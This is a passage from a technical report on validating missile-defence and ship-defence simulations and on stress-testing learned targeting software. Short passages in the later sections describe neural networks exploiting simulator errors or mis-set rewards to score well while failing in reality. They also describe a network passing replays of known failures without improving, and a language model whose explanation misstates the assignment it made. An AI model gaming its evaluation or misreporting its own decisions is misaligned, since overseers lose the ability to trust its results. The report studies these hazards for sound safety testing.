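Ortiz also describes a "chicken and the egg" problem. Testers would like to use the testbed to predict each live firing, but they need data from live firings before they can accredit it to make predictions. The team therefore used stand-alone models for the predictions and recreated each live event in the testbed afterwards. Recreating an event is practical, but it gives weaker evidence than predicting it, because developers who already know the result can adjust the models until they match it. Developers could avoid this by freezing the software and recording its predictions before each firing,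 even if nobody relies on those predictions for planning or safety.

### Comparing many runs with one firing

Thomas and Dickinson worked on this comparison at the Institute for Defense Analyses, in support of DOT&E. The Navy planned one live event for each of four threats, while the testbed could repeat each event tens or hundreds of times. Recording only whether the ship defeated the raid would give one yes-or-no result per live event. Thomas and Dickinson instead compare several continuous measures. In their notional event, two missiles attack and the ship fires two interceptors at each, which gives two initial detection ranges, four miss distances and four intercept ranges.

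They fit a separate statistical model to each measure:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{type}) + \beta_2(\text{threat}) + \beta_3(\text{type}\times\text{threat}) + \delta + \varepsilon$$

- $y$ is the measure, such as detection range, and $\beta_0$ is its baseline.
- The "type" term is the average effect of a test being live or simulated. Testers hope to find that it is close to zero.
- The "threat" term allows for differences between threats, which should be large.
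- The interaction, type × threat, shows whether the gap between live and simulated results depends on the threat. The testbed might be accurate for three threats and wrong for the fourth.
- $\delta$ is a random effect shared by all the readings from one event, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise in each reading.

A model with this kind of shared random effect is called a mixed model. It is needed here because the two missiles in an event are identical and fly similar paths. If the radar detects the first at 12 nautical miles, it will probably detect the second at about the same range, so the second reading adds little information.

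Thomas and Dickinson demonstrate the problem with invented data in which live and simulated detection ranges do not really differ. The data contain two threats, each with one live event and five simulated ones. Each event has two readings, for a total of 24 readings from 12 events. The two readings within an event have a correlation of about 97%.

| | Ordinary regression | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
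| Treats the data as | 24 independent readings | 12 events with two linked readings each |
| Estimated effect of test type | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.01 to 1.31 | −0.44 to 1.77 |
| p-value | 0.0485 | 0.2072 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large if live and simulated results do not differ. Ordinary regression gives a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which would wrongly lead an analyst to conclude that the simulation disagrees with the live tests. The mixed model gives the same estimate of the gap but a wider interval, because it accounts for a correlation of about 91%, estimated from the data, between the two readings in each event. Under this model the difference is, correctly, not significant.

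One invented data set shows that this mistake can happen, but not how often. With readings this closely linked, ordinary regression would reject a perfect simulation more than one time in five, instead of the intended one in 20, according to a rough calculation from the settings used to generate the data.

### Why extra runs add so little

A test of a simulation also needs power, the chance of detecting a real gap between live and simulated results. Thomas and Dickinson calculate the power to detect a gap of one standard deviation, the typical scatter of the readings. With 20 simulated runs per threat, the power is 0.49 if the two detection ranges in each event are perfectly correlated and 0.79 if they are independent. The ranges are probably strongly correlated, so the test could miss an error of this size about half the time.

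More runs would not help much. For one threat, with perfectly correlated readings, the uncertainty in the gap between the live and simulated averages depends on

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{live}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{sim}}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and each $n$ is a number of events. With one live shot, the first fraction is always 1. Going from ten simulated runs to 20 reduces the sum in brackets from 1.10 to 1.05, and an infinite number of runs would only bring it down to 1. A second live shot would bring it down to 0.55 at 20 runs. Applying the same formula to all four threats gives these approximate figures:

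| Live shots per threat | Simulated runs per threat | Chance of noticing a gap of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.52 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.76 |

The chance of detecting an error is much lower if the simulation is wrong about only one of the four threats. Comparing that threat's single live shot with 20 simulated runs would reveal a gap of one standard deviation only about 16% of the time. Thomas and Dickinson also conclude that only more live tests would improve the comparison much, and that the *America* programme could not add any. The Navy still planned 30 runs per scenario, which is reasonable because the extra runs can expose bugs.

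They chose a gap of one standard deviation partly because they had no historical data to suggest a better figure. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends considering the smallest difference that matters in operation separately from the natural scatter of the results. If detection ranges have a standard deviation of two nautical miles, the supersonic missile in the earlier example covers a gap of one standard deviation in four seconds. Four extra seconds were enough to give the simulated ship a second shot and raise its apparent chance of success from 0.64 to 0.92. The planned comparison could therefore have about an even chance of missing an error that changes the conclusion about the ship.

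A single live shot also can't show what kind of error the simulation has. Suppose a real radar detects a missile at nine nautical miles, while the simulated detections average 12 with a standard deviation of one. The simulation may be too optimistic about range, or it may have the right average but too little scatter, and engineers would fix these problems differently. *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data* (Metts and Miller, 2023) presents further formal methods for comparing live results with simulation predictions. Better methods can make fuller use of a live shot, but one shot can't show how much a second would have differed.

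### Agreement needs its own test

Thomas and Dickinson's test starts by assuming that live and simulated results agree, then looks for evidence that they don't. They acknowledge that this supports only a weaker claim, yet they also conclude that the testbed's runs are "providing meaningful data" if test type (live or simulated) has no significant effect. The weaker claim is better justified, because cutting the number of live firings makes the test easier for a simulation to pass.

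An example in the guidebook has the same weakness. A simulation succeeds in eight of 22 runs and the real system in one of four. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 1, so it provides no evidence that the simulation is invalid. But with the same 22 runs, the test would have found a significant difference only if the real system had succeeded in all four trials.

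The Department of Defense guidebook notes that ordinary statistical tests can't prove that a simulation agrees with reality, and it suggests equivalence tests as an alternative. Testers first decide how large a gap between the two they can tolerate. They then assume that the actual gap is at least that large, and the simulation passes only if the data rule this out.

Suppose the simulated detection range must be, on average, within two nautical miles of the real one. Testers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average difference, and the simulation passes if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 nautical miles. The level is 90% because the test checks two limits, with a 5% risk of error at each. The simulation fails if the whole interval lies outside those limits. If the interval crosses a limit, the testers don't have enough data to decide.

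Thomas and Dickinson's invented data would produce this last result. If the ranges are in nautical miles, the live detections average about 1.3 miles further out than the simulated ones, with a 90% interval from about −0.5 to 3.1 miles. (The 1.3 is twice the figure in the table above because of how the model codes the two types of test.) The data therefore show neither a significant difference nor agreement to within two miles.

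A regression that ignores the link between readings is more dangerous in an equivalence test, because it would make the interval too narrow and help a bad simulation pass. In the earlier comparison, the same mistake made a good simulation look bad.

A stricter test also needs more live shots. Suppose the standard deviation is two nautical miles, the readings within each event are perfectly correlated, and testers have one live shot and 20 simulated runs for each of four threats. The interval then extends about 1.7 miles on either side of the estimate, so the simulation passes only if the measured gap is below about 0.3 miles. Even a perfect simulation would pass only 23% of the time, compared with 88% if testers had three live shots per threat.

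This test would fail most good simulations because there are so few firings, but the programme can allow for that by fixing a wider margin in advance. With one shot per threat, the margin would have to be about three nautical miles, or six seconds of a supersonic missile's flight, for a perfect simulation to have an 80% chance of passing. An official might accept a simulation with that margin for comparing two ways to arrange a ship's radars, but not for deciding whether the ship has time for a second shot.

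Testers can also get some live data without firing anything. Ortiz lists tracking exercises among the sources of validation data, and a target can fly past a ship's radar many times. Testers could therefore collect dozens of live readings of detection range and track error, though data on miss distance would still depend on a few interceptors. They could also use the extra passes to check whether the simulation has the right amount of scatter. A simulation with the right average detection range but too little scatter will produce too few late detections, which are the most likely to let a missile through.

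### The Pentagon's procedure

The guidebook adopts a nine-step procedure from the Institute for Defense Analyses. A raid simulation could follow it like this:

1. State the intended use, such as estimating how often one ship class defeats two-missile raids in open ocean.
2. Choose the measures to compare, such as detection range and miss distance.
3. List the factors that could affect them, such as missile speed and sea clutter.
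4. Set the largest acceptable gap between live and simulated results for each measure.
5. Work out how much data it will take to judge whether the gap is acceptable.
6. Run the simulation, compare it with live tests, improve it and repeat.
7. Verify that the final version matches its intended design.
8. Compare the final version with the live data.
9. Decide whether it is acceptable for the intended use.

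For the second step, the guidebook recommends using narrower measures that strongly affect mission success rather than relying on overall success, which live tests can rarely estimate well. This is sensible, but as the notional ship above shows, every narrow measure can be within its tolerance while the raid result is badly wrong. Testers should therefore set the tolerances by varying the measures together in the simulation and checking how much the raid result changes.

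The sixth step also carries a risk, because developers can't use a live firing to improve the simulation and then treat the same firing as an independent check. Ideally, testers would keep some firings back for the final comparison, although this is hard when there are only four.

The procedure also depends on the quality of the referent data. The guidebook uses the term "referent authority" for how credibly a source represents reality. Live data from the system itself have the most authority, while other models and expert judgement have less. If a simulation of a foreign missile agrees with an older simulation, that may only mean that both developers used the same intelligence estimate.

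Analysts also have to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects such as radar noise, and they can estimate it more precisely by running the simulation more times. Knowledge uncertainty comes from missing information, such as how sharply a foreign missile can turn, which more runs can't supply. The guidebook recommends handling the two in nested loops. Analysts pick one possible value for the unknown turn rate, run the simulation many times with different random noise, then repeat this for other turn rates.

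If the simulated ship defeats 92% of raids by missiles that turn gently and 70% of raids by missiles that turn sharply, analysts should report a range of 70% to 92%. An average of 81% would imply that they know how likely each kind of missile is. They should then widen the range to allow for the gap between simulated and live results. The wide range shows that better intelligence on the missile would reduce the uncertainty more than another thousand runs would.

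Accreditation covers only a stated purpose, so it doesn't carry over to a new use, although earlier validation can shorten the work by letting testers concentrate on what has changed. A useful accreditation decision for the notional ship would specify the threats, raid size, sea conditions and software version it covers, and what it excludes, such as rain, jamming or a coastline. The guidebook allows expert judgement where live testing is impossible, provided someone documents the judgement and the reasons for it.

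A simulation that predicts poorly may still be useful for planning tests. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, 2016) gives the example of a torpedo simulation whose accuracy is limited because it cannot fully reproduce ocean conditions. Testers can still use it to explore dozens of factors, find the ones that matter most and plan their in-water trials around them. Accrediting a simulation for planning requires much less evidence than accrediting it to predict how often a weapon will succeed.

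### Where the models stand

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March 2026, shows that US missile defence is still short of models that meet these standards. The Missile Defense Agency has increased the rate at which its models receive independent accreditation, but DOT&E identifies three important gaps:

- There is no accredited model of Patriot. The Army runs Patriot while the Missile Defense Agency runs the wider test architecture, and DOT&E says the Army needs to develop models of Patriot and its new radar that connect to that architecture properly.
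- Nobody has validated the models of debris after an intercept. An optimistic debris model could make every engagement after the first intercept look too easy.
- The agency has no digital simulation of the whole missile defence system. It had been developing one but removed the funding in fiscal year 2024, and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

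These gaps affect raids more than single engagements. A regional defence might use Aegis, THAAD and Patriot together, and each system's results determine what is left for the others. Without an accredited Patriot model, analysts can't say with confidence what happens to missiles that get past the first two. The agency connects real hardware and software in ground tests, but these tests run in real time, which limits how many raids they can cover. A digital simulation could run many more, but it would start with the same unvalidated debris models.

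DOT&E had already listed an adequate, accredited federation of models among the top five challenges the year before. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reported at the time that the gaps also affected the assessment of two planned interceptors, one for homeland defence and one for hypersonic missiles.

In September 2025 the agency completed two sets of formal simulation runs on an Aegis system that defends against missiles in their final phase of flight. DOT&E also recommends that intercept tests with realistic targets come before any future runs of this kind, so that analysts can compare the models with real debris data. Otherwise, programmes may treat the simulation results as settled before anyone knows whether the models were right.

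The Navy has had a similar problem with the destroyer *Zumwalt* and its sister ships. According to DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer*, the programme office recommended accreditation of the raid testbed in December 2024, and the Navy's operational testers finished their runs in May 2025. When DOT&E wrote its annual report, it was still working with them to ensure "appropriate use" of the testbed. The results aren't necessarily wrong, but defining the intended use is the first of the guidebook's nine steps.

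DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reports that unplanned maintenance in early 2025 prevented a series of live missile firings that the Navy needs to validate its simulation of the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*'s defences. The Navy had not rescheduled them. Even if the firings take place, the data will only partly apply to the next carrier, which has different radars and a newer version of the command software. *Ford* is the only ship with its main radar, which the Navy plans to replace.

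### Can more simulation replace scarce live trials?

The case for replacing live trials with a simulation is strongest when the simulation has a long record of matching their results. GAO found one Navy model so accurate that, according to Navy test officials, it has at least halved the number of live tests needed and saved millions of dollars. Simulation can also cover raids that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. It would be wasteful to keep firing missiles to confirm what a well-tested model already predicts reliably.

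However, that model took decades of steady funding and extensive data collection. It lets the Navy run fewer live tests now because the Navy ran so many earlier. A new raid simulation with one live shot per threat doesn't have that record. In the calculation above, unlimited simulated runs raised the chance of noticing an error only from 0.49 to 0.52, while one more live shot per threat raised it to 0.76. Cutting live trials at that stage would remove the evidence needed to show that the simulation can replace them.

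This is one reason the Navy's operational testers want a successor to the ageing Self-Defense Test Ship. The Navy's most recent study of how to replace the ship did not analyse whether digital testing alone could be enough. If Navy leaders want to rely on simulation instead, they would need to do that analysis before the ship retires, while they can still collect live data to compare with the models.

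Keeping and sharing existing data would be a cheaper improvement. GAO found that each shipbuilding programme usually pays for its own models and has little reason to maintain them for others. One of the Navy's warfare centres spends significant money storing important test data on physical hard drives in warehouses, and officials said that data had been lost and collection repeated. If engineers can't find the radar recordings from an old firing, they can't use them to check a new tracker, even though the Navy has already paid for the missile and the target.

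Simulation can also reduce the number of live trials by helping testers choose them. If thousands of simulated raids have the same results at noon and midnight, testers have less reason to fire at both times. If the result depends heavily on how quickly the tracker recovers when a missile turns, the next live target should turn sharply. But this works only for factors that the developers included in the simulation, so testers should save a few firings for conditions that seemed not to matter in the simulation.

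## Searching simulations for failures, including those of learned software

A trusted simulation can run far more raids than a firing range can stage, but the worst failures may be too rare to appear in raids chosen at random. Testers can expose more faults by choosing raids in a way that makes these failures more common, but they then can't treat the share of failed runs as a failure rate.

### Why random runs miss rare failures

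Suppose a defence orders a wrongful engagement in one raid out of every 10,000. If testers simulate 10,000 random raids, there is a 37% chance that they will see no wrongful engagement at all. Measuring the rate takes far more runs. With $N$ runs and a true rate of $P$, the relative standard error (the typical error as a fraction of $P$) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}$$

Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs, according to *A survey of rare event simulation methods for static input–output models* (Morio, Balesdent and colleagues, 2014). That many runs would contain about 100 failures, and chance alone would typically move that count up or down by ten.

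The US Navy's early raid testbed took two hours per run, so a million runs would take 228 years. A digital model that takes one minute per run could finish them in less than a day on a thousand computers. Random sampling can therefore work if the simulation is fast, but a failure rate of one in ten million would need a thousand times as many runs.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers run dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then give each failure a weight that corrects for this:

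$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

- $x_i$ is the set of conditions in run $i$.
- $p(x_i)$ is how likely those conditions are in reality, and $q(x_i)$ is how likely the testers made them.
- The bracketed term is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a defence orders a wrongful engagement whenever a data link drops out while the flight-plan file is out of date. Each condition occurs independently in 1% of raids, so both occur in one raid in 10,000. If testers independently impose each condition in half their runs, a quarter of the runs will fail. Each failure has a weight of (0.01 × 0.01)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.0004, and a quarter of 0.0004 gives the correct failure rate of 0.0001. Estimating that rate with a 10% relative error takes 300 runs this way, compared with a million if the conditions occur at their normal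 rates.

This works so well because the testers already know what causes the failure. Usually they have to find the cause, and one way is the cross-entropy method. Testers run a batch of simulated raids, keep the most dangerous 1% to 20%, shift the sampling towards conditions like those, and repeat. Morio and colleagues warn that the method works poorly when failures occur in several separate regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with three such regions, where adaptive methods can easily miss one and give a biased estimate.

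In the notional defence, suppose a clock fault also causes a wrongful engagement by itself in one raid in 5,000. The true failure rate is then about 3 in 10,000. If testers don't know about the clock fault and leave it at its natural rate, it has about a 6% chance of appearing in their 300 runs. If it doesn't appear, they will report a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, with a misleadingly small estimated error. If it appears once while the link and file are both working, that run will have a weight of about 3.9 and will raise the estimate to about 1.3%, more than 40 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns rare outputs of language models, calls this problem "under-coverage".

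Drawing a tenth of the runs from the original distribution would keep every weight to at most ten. It would not help testers find the clock fault any faster, so they also need searches based on different assumptions.

### Splitting

Splitting breaks one rare event into several more common steps. Testers need a score that shows how close each run came to failure. For wrongful engagements, this could be the highest probability the software assigned to an airliner being hostile.

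Testers run 1,000 random raids and keep the 100 with the highest scores. They copy these until they have 1,000 again, then make small random changes to each copy, such as delaying a flight by a minute. The changes have to follow the real probabilities, and testers discard any that drop the score below the level already reached. They repeat this until the runs reach failure. The overall probability is the product of the steps:

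$$P = P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_K$$

If one run in ten passes each of four levels, the failure probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Estimating it with one round of changes per level takes about 4,000 runs and gives a relative error of 19% at best. About 14,400 runs would reduce that minimum to 10%. The real error will be larger because copies of the same raid remain similar.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests, reports that industry practitioners already use similar techniques but struggle to apply them to scenarios with many variables. Splitting also works badly when the score doesn't rise gradually before a failure. If one stale message raises the estimated probability that an airliner is hostile from 5% to 96%, there may be no intermediate runs to copy. Testers would do better to vary the age of the message directly.

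### Searching for the likeliest failure

A search that looks for any failure may return absurd cases, such as every transponder breaking in the same second. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the goal as

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T} \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

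where $x_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$, such as a turn or a late message, and $s_t$ is the state of the simulation. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. An artificial adversary chooses the disturbances and receives:

- a fixed reward if the run ends in failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not, so that near misses score better than safe runs
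- the logarithm of each disturbance's likelihood, which makes unlikely events costly. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so this matches the formula.

The adversary doesn't need access to the system's internals. At each step it supplies a seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random choices. Engineers can replay the same seeds to recreate a failure and study it. A raid simulation spread over a network may not replay exactly, because messages can arrive in a different order. Testers should therefore run the same seeds twice and check that the results match before they start a search.

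### What the search found in ACAS X

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing the system. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

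The starting positions for two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model of US radar data. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. Simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search found a path to a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters. Random runs with the same computing time found none.

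Several failures involved bad timing. In one, an aircraft received an instruction to climb while it was above the other, but the two crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot obeyed, so climbing brought them closer together. In other cases, a pilot turned sharply or briefly flew against the instruction. Most failures occurred only when several such events happened together.

The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, and it revealed a coordination fault that cannot occur with only two aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with one sending the other a message about which way it will go. Among three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages, and it normally stays level while the others fly around it. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem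 and were working on it. Units that defend together against a raid could have a similar fault, so testing every pair of units wouldn't be enough.

The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search couldn't find failures caused by noisy measurements. The simulation also left out the early traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful, so some of the failures are less likely in practice than in the model. Making ACAS X intervene earlier could prevent a few of these failures, but it would also produce more unnecessary alerts.

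### Finding a failure is not estimating its rate

The 18% figure is the share of starting encounters in which a search succeeded, not the chance of a near collision. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1 in 5,700. The 18% figure is about a thousand times higher because an adversary was steering the aircraft.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) show how much such a figure depends on the method. They simulated a car cutting in front of a self-driving truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position.

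| Method | Runs | Share ending in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The truck's planning software was the same in every row. Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model on the least safe runs, then uses it to produce more. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more likely to occur and more varied. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern, so its hundreds of collisions may reveal only a few faults. Engineers also have to judge whether the planner was at fault in each failure. Of the nine collisions from the diffusion method, four were physically unavoidable and five were the planner's fault.

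A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may have been badly tuned. When Warner and colleagues changed the learning rate, a setting that controls how quickly the adversary adapts, the share of training runs ending in collision fell from 96% to 3%. Testers can plant known faults in a copy of the software and check whether their search finds them.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the total failure probability as separate tasks. The most likely failure path may not come from the most common cause of failure. Suppose a clock fault causes failure along one path with a probability of 1 in a million, while stale data can cause failure along 10,000 different paths, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million.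 The clock fault has the most likely path, but failures from stale data are 100 times as common.

### Aiming the search at safety

Engineers have already extended adaptive stress testing from aircraft to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). For a raid defence, the search doesn't need to control the attackers. Testers can replay a fixed set of raids and let the search vary only civil traffic and ordinary faults:

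| Failure class | What the search varies | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful engagement | Flight delays, broken transponders, amount of civil traffic | Any order to engage a friendly, neutral or civilian object |
| Swapped tracks | Routes of friendly aircraft, missed radar looks | A label or a "do not engage" order moves to the wrong object |
| Stale identity data | Age of flight-plan files and shared labels | Old data makes a protected aircraft eligible for engagement |
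| Lost links | Start and length of each outage | The system fires without a required approval, or units act on conflicting tracks |
| Unsafe recovery | Time of a restart, order in which components return | The system carries out an old order or forgets a "do not engage" order |

Failures during recovery need a separate search because most tests end when the fault does. Suppose a link returns after 30 seconds and delivers an engagement order sent as the outage began. The order may have been correct when an officer sent it, but the track could now belong to another aircraft. Testers should let each run continue until the system has handled all the delayed messages.

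The search also needs probabilities for these events, but good data on rare faults may not exist. Warner and colleagues took their sensor errors from an assumed safety requirement instead of measuring a real sensor. A raid tester could likewise take link delays from the specification. The search should cover the whole permitted range, not just the longest delay, because a shorter delay might cause a failure by delivering a message just as a track changes number.

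### What learned software adds

Some developers train neural networks to choose engagements. If they train and test a network in the same simulator, it can learn to rely on the simulator's errors. For example, a network trained with radar detections that arrive two seconds too early may learn to wait for a better shot. It will score well in that simulator but fire too late in reality. A simulator accredited for estimating raid defeat isn't necessarily suitable for training.

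Mistakes in the reward can be just as serious. Suppose a network loses one point for each leaker and nothing for wrongful engagements or for using interceptors. Its best policy is to fire at everything. If the penalty for each wrongful engagement is instead 10 points and every shot works, the best policy is to fire only when the probability that the object is hostile is above 10/11, or about 91%. With a penalty of 100 points, the threshold is about 99.0%.

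The airliner in the earlier example, which the system rated 96% likely to be hostile because of an old flight-plan file, would be safe only under the higher penalty. Once a second ship repeated the wrong label, the figure rose to 99.2%, and even the higher penalty would not protect the airliner. Raising the penalty again would spare it, but the label would still be wrong and the system would engage fewer real threats. Developers should therefore put absolute prohibitions in separate rules that have their own identity check.

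Networks can also be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and their output may give no sign of this. For example, a network trained on raids with 20 airliners nearby will still produce an answer when there are 80. Retraining a network to fix one problem can also change its behaviour in very different situations, because retraining can alter every parameter.

### Reinforcement learning for drone defence

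In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a network to choose which drone each of four weapons should engage. Each simulated raid had 50 drones attacking an area with three protected zones of different value. The network trained for 80 million steps and received noisy estimates of each drone's position and explosive power. Palmas then compared it over 500 raids with a hand-written rule and with random choice.

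| Average result | Hand-written rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, as a share of the maximum | 52.14% | 40.70% |
| Time weapons spent tracking a target | 53.29% | 66.81% |
| Weapon use | 54.99% | 63.29% |

The learned policy reduced damage by about 22%, but the hand-written rule may have been a weak baseline. As printed, the rule divides a drone's distance from each zone by that zone's value and radius, adds the results, and gives priority to the drones with the lowest totals. Distance from the least valuable zone therefore counts ten times as much as distance from the most valuable one, so a drone above the least valuable zone ranks as more urgent than an identical drone above the most valuable. If the code matches the formula, some of the improvement may come from this flaw. Palmas did not compare the network with an optimiser for the standard assignment formula.

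The study also doesn't test whether the network would avoid firing at objects that aren't hostile. Every object is a hostile drone, and the network must choose a target for each weapon at every step, with no option to hold fire. The reward depends only on damage to the zones. There are no decoys, and the drones follow routes set in advance. The zones, weapons and number of drones were the same in every raid, although Palmas says the policy adapts to new layouts without retraining. The tests also used the simulator the network trained in.

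Palmas intends the network to advise human operators, who could then catch its mistakes. The study included no operators, so it provides no evidence about whether they would catch them.

### A language model for assignment

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose language model, to make the same kind of decision. Their simulation had ten interceptors, ten targets and three protected sites. At each decision, the program sent the model a text description of distances, closing speeds, threat levels and the previous assignment. The model returned a list matching interceptors to targets.

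The simulated defence intercepted all ten targets within the first 290 seconds of the simulation. Autenrieb and Ostermann report "similar or comparable" performance from the Hungarian algorithm, a mixed-integer solver and an auction method, but give no table of results. The test covered only one scenario, so it cannot establish a success rate. The targets didn't manoeuvre, the model received complete information about them, and no friendly or civilian aircraft were present. The test therefore shows that the model can produce a workable assignment, but not that it improves on methods that need less computation.

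Each query took one to two seconds, which may be acceptable in a 290-second scenario. But the supersonic missile in the earlier example arrives 20 seconds after it appears, so a two-second query would use a tenth of the warning time.

Autenrieb and Ostermann also say that the model makes decisions easier to interpret. In their sample reply, however, the explanation describes two interceptors as reassigned, although the assignment is identical to the previous one in the sample prompt. The sample is only an illustration, but it shows why testers should compare each explanation with the order it accompanies. They could also renumber the targets and repeat the query. If the model then sends an interceptor to a different physical object, the numbering has influenced the decision.

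### Rules that limit what the software can do

A small, separate program can check every order before it reaches a weapon. It might block an order if the identity data are too old, the track is marked "do not engage", or a required approval is missing. The learned policy can then choose only among permitted engagements.

Palmas uses a related method, called action masking, to stop the network from choosing drones that have already been destroyed or have hit a target. Masking made training about ten times faster. Developers could use the same mechanism to exclude protected tracks and add an option to hold fire.

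Testers should check the rules without relying on the learned policy to behave well. They can replace it with a program that issues every possible order. With four weapons and 50 tracks, there are 200 weapon-track pairs at any moment, so testers can try them all and confirm that every forbidden order is blocked. They should also count blocked engagements of real threats, because a rule that blocks everything would pass a test that checks only for wrongful engagements.

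The rules still depend on their inputs. If an airliner is labelled "hostile" and its data look recent, the checking program may let the order through. A separate source of identity would help if it does not get its labels from the same network.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor tracks the system during operation and switches to a simpler method when there are signs of a problem. These might include inputs that don't resemble the training data, late messages, or a large difference between the outputs of the learned policy and a conventional optimiser.

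Autenrieb and Ostermann use a basic monitor that checks the format of each reply, repeats the query if the reply is malformed, and falls back on a conventional solver after repeated errors or a timeout. It also changes any target number outside the allowed range to the nearest valid one. This is risky because a nonsensical reply can become a valid order against the wrong target. Later checks may catch some of these errors, but rejecting the reply would be safer. Repeating a query takes time, so the program should have a conventional plan ready before the first query.

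To test a monitor, engineers can inject faults and measure how many it detects, how long it takes to switch, and whether the defence performs safely during and after the switch. They also need hours of ordinary traffic to measure false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks will interrupt the system about nine times a day, and crews may start to ignore it.

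### Formal checks of small components

A formal check proves that a mathematical model of a component obeys a stated rule in every case the model covers. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can verify some properties of small neural networks this way, but that these methods generally can't handle large ones. The program that checks orders is better suited to formal checking. If its decision depends on 12 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can examine all 4,096 combinations.

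The rule itself can be wrong. An engineer might prove that the system never engages a protected track number, but that proof would not protect the airliner in the earlier example, whose number changed from 27 to 31. The rule has to follow the object when its track number changes, so the proof must include part of the tracker or make an assumption about it. Lee and colleagues say that exhaustive methods scale poorly to large, complex systems, so formal studies often simplify the model or cover only part of the system. Testers should list each simplification and use simulation to look for cases where it does not hold.

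### Held-out simulators

Developers never use a held-out simulator to train or tune the software. Ideally, another team builds it with different models of the radar, messages and civil traffic. A large drop in performance on the held-out simulator suggests that the network has learned peculiarities of its training simulator, although the held-out simulator could also be wrong. Similar performance on both is less informative if the two teams used the same incorrect data.

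Failures should also be checked on more realistic equipment. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a scenario may cause a failure in a simulator but not on the real system, or the reverse. Their method runs some scenarios on both systems and learns how the results differ in each part of the scenario space. It then chooses further tests that are likely to expose failures and unlike those already run. In tasks that included driving and a four-legged robot, it found up to twice as many failures as the comparison methods.

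For a raid defence, the cheap system could be a digital simulation and the expensive one a hardware-in-the-loop test. If engineers can afford 100 hardware runs, they might use most of them on predicted failures and the rest on raids that the defence survives in simulation, because only those raids can reveal failures that the simulation misses.

### Repeating the tests after every change

After an update, testers should replay every failure they have found before to check whether old faults have returned. They should also run a new search, because the new version may fail in different places.

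Lee and colleagues developed a version of adaptive stress testing that compares two systems. It runs both with the same seeds and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. Searching from 2,700 encounters for failures of each system that the other avoided, they found near collisions only with ACAS X in 10 and only with TCAS in 22. ACAS X was safer overall, but its later alerts, which reduced unnecessary warnings, sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending quickly.

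An average would not show such a difference. Suppose the old and new versions of a defence each fail in 20 of 100,000 simulated raids. The failure rate hasn't changed, but the new version's 20 failures could all be in raids that the old one handled safely. Running both versions on the same raids would reveal this.

When engineers update conventional code, they can sometimes retest only the parts that the update could affect. They cannot limit retesting this way after retraining a network, so they should repeat the full set of searches and tests on held-out simulators. They also need to freeze the exact version they tested. If a defence used a language model through an outside service, the provider could change the model while the defence's own code stayed the same.

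Testers should withhold some past failures from the developers, because a network trained on all known failures may pass a replay of them without handling similar cases any better.

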